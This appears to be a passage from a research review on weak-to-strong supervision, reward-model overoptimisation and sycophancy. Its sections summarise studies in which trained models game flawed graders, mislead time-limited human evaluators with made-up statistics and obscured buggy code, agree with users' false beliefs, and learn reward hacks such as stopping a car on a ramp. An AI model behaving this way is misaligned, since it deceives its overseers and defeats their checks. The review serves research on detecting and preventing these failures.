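The experiments used three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into yes/no questions. In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle from lichess.org. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller had preferred; the comparisons were ones OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

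Students beat their teachers in almost every combination of sizes. How much of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Performance gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even for very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
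| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

The weakest result is on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than the people rating them. However, they measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

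The chess results also show a weakness of the measure. The pretraining data contained chess games, so the larger models could already solve some puzzles before training on a teacher's labels. Some students of very weak teachers got worse after this training, and comparing a student only with its teacher misses that decline.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In the theory of early stopping, a student can be most accurate partway through training, and Burns and colleagues saw this on the reward-modelling task. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then started falling well before it had gone through the data once. Accuracy usually kept rising throughout training when the two were close in size.

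A student that has seen each example at most once can't have memorised individual wrong labels by repetition, so it must have learned some of the teacher's systematic errors.

Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 points on the language tasks. A developer without true labels could stop when the student best matches the teacher's labels on held-out examples, but this left the student about 10 points short of the peak. The true differences may be slightly smaller, because picking the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements overstates the peak.

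### How much students copy

Counting how often the student and the teacher give the same answer measures imitation more directly. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, on all three tasks and at every model size, so the students were copying some of their teachers' mistakes.

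With only two possible answers, a little arithmetic shows how many. Let w be the teacher's accuracy and c the share of its mistakes that the student copies. Where the teacher is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. The two rates can therefore differ only where the teacher is wrong:

$$\text{agreement} - \text{student's accuracy} = (1-w)(2c-1)$$

A student agrees with its teacher more often than it is correct exactly when it copies more than half of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions, and its student repeats 95% of the teacher's right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The student's accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%, which is 8.5 points higher than the teacher's even though the student copies most of the teacher's mistakes. Its agreement with the teacher is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

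Surprisingly, larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller students did, despite their greater capacity to copy. The difference was especially clear on questions that the teacher got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when labels are limited. Earlier work on distillation, in which a student learns to match another model's predictions, had also found such matching surprisingly hard.

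This fits the theory if pretraining makes the truth quicker to learn than the teacher's errors, and if this effect is stronger in bigger models. It may not hold for other teachers, because a large model might learn their errors easily.

### Errors of a known kind

Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the models. In the cleanest of these experiments, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that one language model computes for a set of science questions. The teacher could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could represent any function the teacher could.

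They compared three kinds of error:

- The teacher's own errors, which the student could reproduce perfectly. The student improved very little on the teacher, and agreed with it far more often than the teacher was right.
- Random errors, made by flipping true labels until they were only as accurate as the teacher's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- A mixture, made by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this teacher had before the flips.

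The mixture is the most informative case because the same set of labels contained both kinds of error. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory predicts.

Burns and colleagues then returned to ordinary fine-tuning and made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real teacher's. One set had its errors on the longest questions, another on the shortest. Others had errors on the questions where a model trained on true labels was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. The performance gap recovered varied widely between these equally accurate sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, a simple rule to learn, the student began to copy them much sooner than it copied a real teacher's errors. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training.

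In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's verdict and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could match every label by copying the verdict. The average performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The added sentence made the teacher easier to predict but didn't change the student's knowledge or the accuracy of the labels.

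### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on the language tasks was a change to the training loss that lets the student trust its own judgement. Write f for the student's probability of "yes" and f_w for the teacher's. Round the student's answer to a firm yes (1) or no (0), and call the result f̂. The *confidence loss* is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

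where CE is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target. Training on this loss is the same as training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f$.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70%, but the student leans towards "no", which counts as 0. With α at 0.75, which Burns and colleagues used for the largest students, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student trains towards "no". It would do so even if the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 100%, because the blended label would then be 0.25. Smaller students had an α of 0.5, which lets them override the teacher whenever its probability is below 100%. In both cases α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, which gave the student some time to learn the task from the teacher's labels.

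For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few cases, the student's agreement with the teacher fell below its own accuracy, which by the formula above means that it copied fewer than half of the teacher's errors. The student also lost less accuracy late in training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, stopping at the best moment instead of when the student best matched the teacher gained about 5 points, compared with 15 without the confidence loss.

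But the confidence loss makes the student more certain of whatever it already leans towards, right or wrong. If the teacher is right in the example and the student is wrong, the blended label is still 0.175, and training reinforces the student's mistake. The method therefore helps only where the student's leaning is right more often than the label it overrules. That is likely when a very large model learns from a very small one, but less likely when the two are close in size, where the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also failed to help on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

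A second weakness of the confidence loss is how it rounds. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch of examples rounds to "yes". This suited their datasets, which they had balanced to have about as many yeses as noes. If only 10% of the true answers were "yes", the same rule would round five times as many examples to "yes" as it should. A developer would have to estimate the right proportion from the teacher's labels, which may be biased. The method is also practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so it does not carry over directly to writing text or code.

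When copying the teacher was trivial, the confidence loss recovered an average of 4.6% of the gap, and results varied widely between tasks. It helped on several tasks, but in most cases the student still did little better than its teacher.

### Remedies that theory suggests

Several other remedies suggested by the theory did not work. Penalising large weights or restricting how much the model can change should make small, slowly learned errors harder to fit. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and low-rank updates, and found no significant improvement. They also trained the student to give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, which is close to the robustness that the neighbour theory requires, but this didn't help on the datasets they tried.

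These were early experiments without careful tuning, so they are weak evidence against the theory. One possible reason for the failures is that large students already had difficulty copying their teachers, so regularisation could add little. The paraphrases may have failed because the teacher misjudged them in the same way as the originals, as with the sarcastic film review.

Discarding the teacher's less confident labels also had limited value. Training on only the 5% to 20% of examples where the teacher was most confident helped when the teacher's labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

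Two remedies worked on particular tasks. In chess, Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This *bootstrapping* improved the results, especially for the largest students, because chess students learned well from teachers close to their own size. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points, presumably because the student became more familiar with the kind of material it had to judge. Also stopping training at the best possible point brought the total to between 30% and 40%, but finding that point requires true labels.

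Another experiment suggests that a student can learn more from flawed labels than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit a linear classifier to an untrained student's internal activations, and the classifier reached 72% accuracy. After the student had trained on the teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though its outputs still repeated some of the teacher's errors.

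### When the teacher and the student see different groups

The teachers in these experiments learned from the same mix of examples they later labelled. But a hospital might train a teacher on records from one population and use it to label records from another. Liu and colleagues tested how much this mismatch matters, using image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the correct label. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. The other 5% are the *minority group*, in which the background is misleading.

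Their theory predicts the student's gain from three numbers: the minority's share in the teacher's training data (ℓ), in the data the student learns from (u) and in the test data (t). In the simplest case, the student has plenty of labels, and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. The gain is then proportional to

$$(p-1) + D\left[(t-\ell)^2 - (u-\ell)^2\right]$$

Here p is the number of features the teacher uses for each feature the task needs, and D measures how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's representation. The first term is noise in the teacher's predictions that the student filters out, and the second depends on the mismatch.

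Suppose p is 2, the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's training data, and the test data are balanced. If the student's data also have a 40% minority, the gain is 1 + 0.01D, which is always positive. If the student's data have only a 10% minority, the gain is 1 − 0.08D, which is negative when D exceeds 12.5. More labels won't help in that case, because the formula already assumes the student has plenty.

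The first term also depends on how different the two models are. If the student represents the groups much as the teacher does, it reproduces more of the teacher's noise, and the term shrinks. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where they could set the similarity directly.

The experiments on real images used five pretrained vision models, which gave ten pairs of teacher and student on each of four datasets. The pretrained networks stayed fixed, and only a final classification layer was trained. One dataset was Waterbirds. The other three showed faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men, cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, and nine kinds of object on matching or random backgrounds. All the test sets were balanced.

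| Teacher's training data | Change to the student's data | Effect on average accuracy gain | Effect on accuracy gain for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Larger minority share | Rose in 36 of 40 comparisons | Rose in 29 of 30 |
| Very small minority share | Raised from the teacher's share to balanced | Fell in 32 of 40 | Fell in 22 of 30 |

The second row is surprising. The teacher was the same throughout, so a smaller gain means that the student became less accurate. More balanced data thus made the student worse, usually on the worst-off group as well. This is probably because a teacher that relies on backgrounds mislabels many minority pictures, so adding more of them to the student's data adds more systematically wrong labels. A developer who collects balanced data to make a model fairer could therefore do harm if a biased teacher supplies the labels.

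Liu and colleagues' remedy trains the student a second time. After the first round, it selects the examples on which the student is most confident, and retrains the student on the teacher's labels for those examples. The retraining uses a gentler loss called *generalised cross-entropy*,

$$\frac{1 - P^{\,q}}{q}$$

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this multiplies the pull of each label by P^q. If q is 0.7 and the student gives the teacher's label a probability of only 1%, the label pulls about 4% as hard as it normally would. The student can thus disagree firmly with a label without training dragging it back.

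The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of the 70 combinations that Liu and colleagues report. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on the faces to 11.7% on the nine kinds of object. On Waterbirds with a biased teacher, accuracy on the worst group rose by 32%. Liu and colleagues compared the remedy with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss only on Waterbirds, where the remedy's relative improvement was 3 to 6 percentage points larger.

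With a biased teacher, most of the benefit came from the choice of examples. Using all the examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to the ordinary loss lowered it by 1 point or less. The examples on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. So the remedy improved results on the minority by removing most minority pictures from the training data. This makes sense if the teacher's labels for those pictures were doing more harm than good, but it also means the student learns about the minority mainly from its pretraining. A student whose pretraining had left it with the same bias as its teacher would probably gain much less.

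Liu and colleagues also chose the share of examples to keep and the value of q by trying several combinations. A developer with no true labels would have less evidence for choosing among them.

### Where the teacher lacks knowledge

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, studied where a student makes mistakes when it is trained toward two conflicting aims. They trained reward models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, using labels from a weaker model, and then added the second aim. They report that the students tended to sacrifice harmlessness in cases that the student understood and the teacher didn't, which they call *weak-to-strong deception*.

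The teachers and students were open models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Later experiments added Mistral-7B and Llama models with up to 70 billion. Each test item had one harmful and one harmless answer. Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing an item if, after training on true labels, it gave the harmless answer a probability of at least 75%.

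They trained each student in three ways:

- With *no conflict*, the student learned only from the teacher's labels about harmlessness.
- With *explicit conflict*, an extra term in the loss rewarded the student for preferring the harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way.
- With *implicit conflict*, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons about helpfulness, which can pull against harmlessness.

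Among the items that the student got right without a conflict but wrong with one, the *deception score* is the share that the student knew and the teacher didn't. If there were 200 such items, and the student knew 80 of them and the teacher didn't, the score would be 0.4.

Scores in the reward-modelling experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher. They were higher with more capable students and less capable teachers. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models directly on the teacher's preferences, without using a separate reward model or showing the student how confident the teacher was.

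Those direct experiments are also an exception to Burns and colleagues' finding that students nearly always beat their teachers. Students taught by the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than those models.

### Whether "deception" is the right word

To deceive a teacher, a student would have to represent what the teacher knows and use that to mislead it. The deception score measures only where the student's mistakes fall. They would fall in the same places even without deception, because a teacher's labels have little influence where the teacher is unsure.

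The explicit conflict shows this most clearly, because the loss can be worked out by hand. Let T be the teacher's probability for the harmless answer and m the student's. When the student leans towards the harmful answer, its loss in Yang and colleagues' main experiments is

$$\mathrm{CE}(m, T) + 0.5\,\mathrm{CE}(m, 0)$$

which is lowest at m = T/1.5. If the teacher is 90% sure, the lowest point is at 0.6, so training brings the student back to the harmless answer. If the teacher is only 60% sure, the lowest point is at 0.4, and the student stays with the harmful one. The switch comes at T = 0.75, which is also the level of confidence at which Yang and colleagues start counting an item as known. The loss therefore holds the student's mistakes in place on just the kind of item that the teacher doesn't know, and corrects them on the kind it does. A student with no notion of having a teacher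 would behave in the same way.

The score could also rise with the student's ability without any deception. A more capable student knows more items, so a larger share of the items it loses will be ones it knew. Yang and colleagues considered this. With the largest GPT-2 as teacher, they found that the score grew faster than the share of all items that the student knew and the teacher didn't, and they inferred that stronger models are more prone to deceive. But this comparison assumes that an honest student would lose items evenly across the test set. If training on weak labels makes a student more likely to lose items that the teacher doesn't know, the score should exceed that share even without deception.

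Yang and colleagues kept only the teacher's labels that were correct and confident, but the score didn't improve. They take this as a sign that students may work out what their teachers know in some subtler way. However, the filter also removes the examples that could have taught the student about harmlessness where the teacher is weak, so little in the training data counters a conflicting aim there.

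Students trained without any conflict also made mistakes on items that the teacher didn't know and that the same model got right after training on true labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in this case. Under the definitions used for imitation, these mistakes count as inheritance.

The results also come from single training runs, although the pattern held across many pairs of models and several definitions of what a model knows. An experiment could provide better evidence for deception by changing what the student can infer about its teacher, keeping the labels equally accurate, and testing whether the student makes mistakes on different examples.

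Even if the students aren't deceiving anyone, a supervisor who checks their work will notice mistakes on familiar questions and miss those on unfamiliar ones, where these students made many of their mistakes. Yang and colleagues compare this with *reward hacking*, in which a model does well on what its grader can judge and badly on what the grader can't. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model consistently lowered the deception scores, though not to zero. The intermediate model knows some of the items that the original teacher didn't, so there are fewer items that the final student's direct supervisor doesn't know.

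### Weak models in place of human supervisors

All these experiments use a small model, or labels altered by a rule, as a stand-in for a person who can't fully judge a more capable model. Burns and colleagues name two main ways this comparison may be too optimistic.

First, human errors may be easier to copy. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting what small language models would say, and the larger students were particularly bad at it. If human mistakes are as easy to predict as the verdicts that Burns and colleagues wrote into the questions, most of the improvement could disappear. They propose testing this with real people, for example by having eight-year-olds label data for a strong model.

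The second is that the students may have seen the tasks before. Simple science questions and their answers are common on the internet, so a teacher's labels may only draw out what the student has already learned from people's correct explanations. Knowledge that no person has could be harder to draw out. To test the effect of earlier exposure, Burns and colleagues used vision models pretrained without any labels as students. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Students can therefore beat their teachers without having seen labelled examples in pretraining. But people can recognise the objects in these photographs, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack.

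Most of the reported results are also averages, which can hide amplified errors, as with the front-on trucks. Another chess experiment by Burns and colleagues is a mild example. They trained models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, as a supervisor who couldn't solve harder ones might do. The models did better than untrained ones on puzzles overall, but no better, and sometimes slightly worse, on the hardest puzzles.

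Agreement figures can also hide amplification. The earlier student would have the same 78.5% accuracy and 84.5% agreement whether its new mistakes were spread evenly across questions or all fell on one kind, such as questions involving sarcasm.

Measuring accuracy for each group, as Liu and colleagues did, would reveal the problem, but only if someone knows which groups to check. They could do this on only three of their four datasets, because the fourth had no clearly defined worst group. The groups that matter most may be those the supervisor doesn't recognise and so can't label or count.

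## Experiments in which models optimise a grader's score

In theory, a student that optimises a flawed score can improve for a while and then get worse. To find when it starts to get worse, researchers need the true reward of many outputs at many levels of optimisation pressure, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward.

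### A reward model in place of the truth

Their *gold model* had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model scored pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons without any new human labels.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They served as the graders.
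3. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters optimised a grader's score, either by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning, and the gold model scored the results.

The grader's score kept rising with optimisation pressure, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R for the gain in gold score. Two formulas fit the curves:

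$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α reflects how fast the gold score rises early on, and β how strongly the grader's errors then lower it. Both depend on the grader and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the base policy's level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

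For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. It would lose the whole gain only at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples. A developer who draws too many samples in this case wastes computing power and loses some of the gain, but won't end up below the base policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small changes to the model, because its slope at zero is infinite.

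Larger graders gave predictably better results. For best-of-N, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the grader's size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the benefit came from a smaller β. If α is 1, cutting β from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the peak by 81% and moves it to a KL divergence 7.4 times as large.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, graders of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons made a large difference, but going over the same comparisons four times made none.

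### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, which they tested with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their graders have 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest dataset contains 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 chat prompts. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence in nats, the gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

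$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The logarithm appears because ranking many answers takes a lot of comparisons. If the grader compares every pair once, ranking 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons and ranking 1,000 takes 499,500. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2, so a hundred times as many comparisons raises the gain by less than a third.

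The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with log M, so with a hundred times more data, K should rise by only about 4.6 nats. Optimising less leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while optimising more risks overoptimisation. The formula levels off instead of falling, so it doesn't show how much harm overoptimisation does. In the experiments, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M in every setting tested.

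### Larger students and flawed graders

Gao and colleagues optimised students with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same grader and found that the larger student did not exploit it more, though one might expect a more capable student to do so. The gap between the grader's score and the gold score was almost the same for both students, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger student started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation.

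Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a COVID outbreak, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. Within each task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

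In one traffic task, self-driving cars have to merge onto a highway. The true reward includes short journey times, but the flawed reward measures average speed instead. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and have to slow to 27 when another car merges. The average speed of all 21 is 27. If the merging car stops on the ramp forever, the others can stay at 30, and the average is 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6. Large networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, whereas small ones learned to merge.

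Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. In the Atari game, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. In traffic control, finer control of the car's acceleration left the score about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing for infection also left the score about the same but slightly lowered the true reward.

One of the five failures is debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks kept patients safer but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. A patient who can afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

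The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Gao and colleagues' larger student was only five times the size of the smaller one, and both were pretrained language models that could already write a wide range of answers. In best-of-N sampling, the answer the grader scores highest is also selected automatically, so a student needs no skill to exploit the grader. Pan and colleagues' networks learned each task from scratch, and the smaller ones never found the strategies that the larger ones exploited. A network can use a loophole only if it can find it, which would also explain why some of the drops were sudden.

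Gao and colleagues warn that a wider range of model sizes might reveal a trend, and that their formulas may fail for models able to manipulate a grader deliberately, so their result doesn't show that capability is harmless in general. Four of the nine rewards that Pan and colleagues tested caused no such failure as networks grew, so their result doesn't show that capability always hurts.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Overoptimisation still occurred, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning still fitted the results. But in this setting, smaller students relied more heavily than larger ones on simple features such as length.

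### What a synthetic truth cannot establish

Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, even when they are wrong. They print some best-of-N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Answer | Grader's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

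The step from the sponge answer to the tornado answer is overoptimisation as the experiment defines it. But the gold model scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so the experiment counts the last answer as the best of the three. Scores on a single question are noisy. The curves reduce this noise by averaging over many questions, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the gold model makes repeatedly.

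Such experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, but not how far the large one departs from what people want. A student that learned to exploit an error both reward models share would appear to improve. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. If so, the curves may not hold for human raters. The 70-billion-parameter gold model has the same limits. The evidence supports the general shape of the curves better than it supports any particular safe amount of optimisation.

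A fixed gold model also can't show whether optimisation makes people worse judges. That takes people, and tasks with known answers.

### When people judge the outputs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Groups of readers with no time limit determined the correct answers. In the other, the model wrote Python programs for difficult problems, and the programs had to pass an average of 34 tests per problem.

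The students were open models with 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning against three graders:

- a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit;
- a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots;
- for programs, a rule that a program passes if it gets through the two simplest of the problem's tests.

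The last grader imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. Full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate the outputs. They had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it did change the evaluators' verdicts.

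| Grader used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs became more convincing. After training with the first grader, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Assuming half of the answers they judged were correct, their Youden's index fell from 0.14 to −0.17. According to the theory of pass/fail graders, further training on their verdicts would then teach the model to give wrong answers.

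The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging what the model wrote after training. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. Errors increased for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the grader.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the real tests. The version from before training passed 58% of the real tests but failed the evaluator's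 first test.

The student never trained on these evaluators' verdicts, so what it learned from the graders carried over to people. This can happen without any intention to mislead, because training rewarded whatever got past the graders, and the graders shared weaknesses with the people they imitated. Correctness barely changed, so the student mostly inherited the base policy's errors instead of amplifying them, but a supervisor would catch fewer of them.

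A control run suggests that the graders caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the student became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The evidence comes from small models on two tasks, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. More time might have helped them, but careful ratings alone don't prevent the problem, since the first grader learned from judgements made without a time limit.

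### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory of sycophancy by measuring how public reward models score agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer or the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it.

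Corrections had a higher average reward than agreeing answers on most prompts, but the reverse was true on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was slightly larger for "Are you sure?" and similar across the reward models.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. They applied best-of-N sampling to a different model from the one that had written the test answers. As their theory predicts, agreement rose with N on prompts where agreeing had the higher average reward and fell on the rest.

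They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic, on average across all prompts, than the model before that training. This can happen even if correction earns a higher reward than agreement on most prompts. Suppose agreement rises from 30% to 60% on 35 of 100 prompts and falls from 30% to 20% on the other 65. The average rises from 30% to 34%. A developer who checks only which response earns more reward on average could miss the prompts that cause the increase.

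The best-of-N result is good evidence for the direction of the effect. It is weaker evidence for the size of the effect in a deployed assistant, because the researchers wrote false beliefs into the prompts and measured the reward on answers written for the experiment. The comparison with reinforcement learning is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the same prompts caused the rise.

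### Random errors in pass/fail grades

For pass/fail graders, the theory predicts that the outcome of training depends on the sign of Youden's index J. Rad and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs, and corrupted the test results at different rates. They trained for two passes over the data and measured accuracy on problems outside the training set.

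Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted. This result is useful because the equation describes only the prompts used in training.

However, the grades were corrupted at random, which is the case the equation was designed for. The runs don't show what happens when the same wrong programs pass every time. Two training passes are also too few to confirm that noise affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy.

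Random errors seem fairly harmless at realistic rates. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Plesner and colleagues (2026) found little damage when they flipped up to 15% of the grader's verdicts, with new random errors on each pass. Egashira and colleagues instead made the grader systematically accept some wrong answers in arithmetic tasks. The results ranged from a plateau below the best accuracy to complete collapse, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate.

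### Test suites with natural gaps

Both of those experiments used artificial errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, from July 2026, instead studied the gaps in the real test suite of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extension called MBPP+ adds about a hundred more tests per problem. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones counts as a *false positive*.

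The study trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on the same 250 problems for 400 steps. One copy earned rewards from the original, "leaky" tests and the other from the extra tests. Everything else was the same. The study repeated the comparison with five random seeds and then with two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The main hypotheses were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before the relevant data existed.

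The leaky tests did little measurable harm on new problems. The copy trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, and the upper confidence bound of 0.75 points was within the preregistered margin of 1.5. The share of false positives stayed flat during training in two of the models and fell in the third, and it didn't grow in a run twice as long.

Yet an audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model found that 47.6% were actually wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The shares for the other two models were 45% and 63%. Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because some of the extra tests contain errors. The audit was exploratory and not preregistered.

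Both findings can hold because a student can be rewarded for mistakes without making them more often relative to its correct answers. Suppose that on one problem 50% of the base policy's programs are correct, 40% contain a bug that the tests miss, and 10% fail. If training removes the failing programs and the other two kinds keep their ratio, 56% of the student's programs will be correct and 44% will have the bug. True accuracy has risen by 6 points, but every program now passes the tests. The bug makes up 44% of the rewarded programs both before and after training, but its frequency among all programs rises from 40% to 44%. A stable share of the rewards therefore doesn't rule out some amplification on individual problems.

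Such bugs also don't spread easily to new problems. In the largest category of false positives examined in the study, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests, according to the study, that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. This may also explain the contrast with Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where the errors followed patterns that a student could learn.

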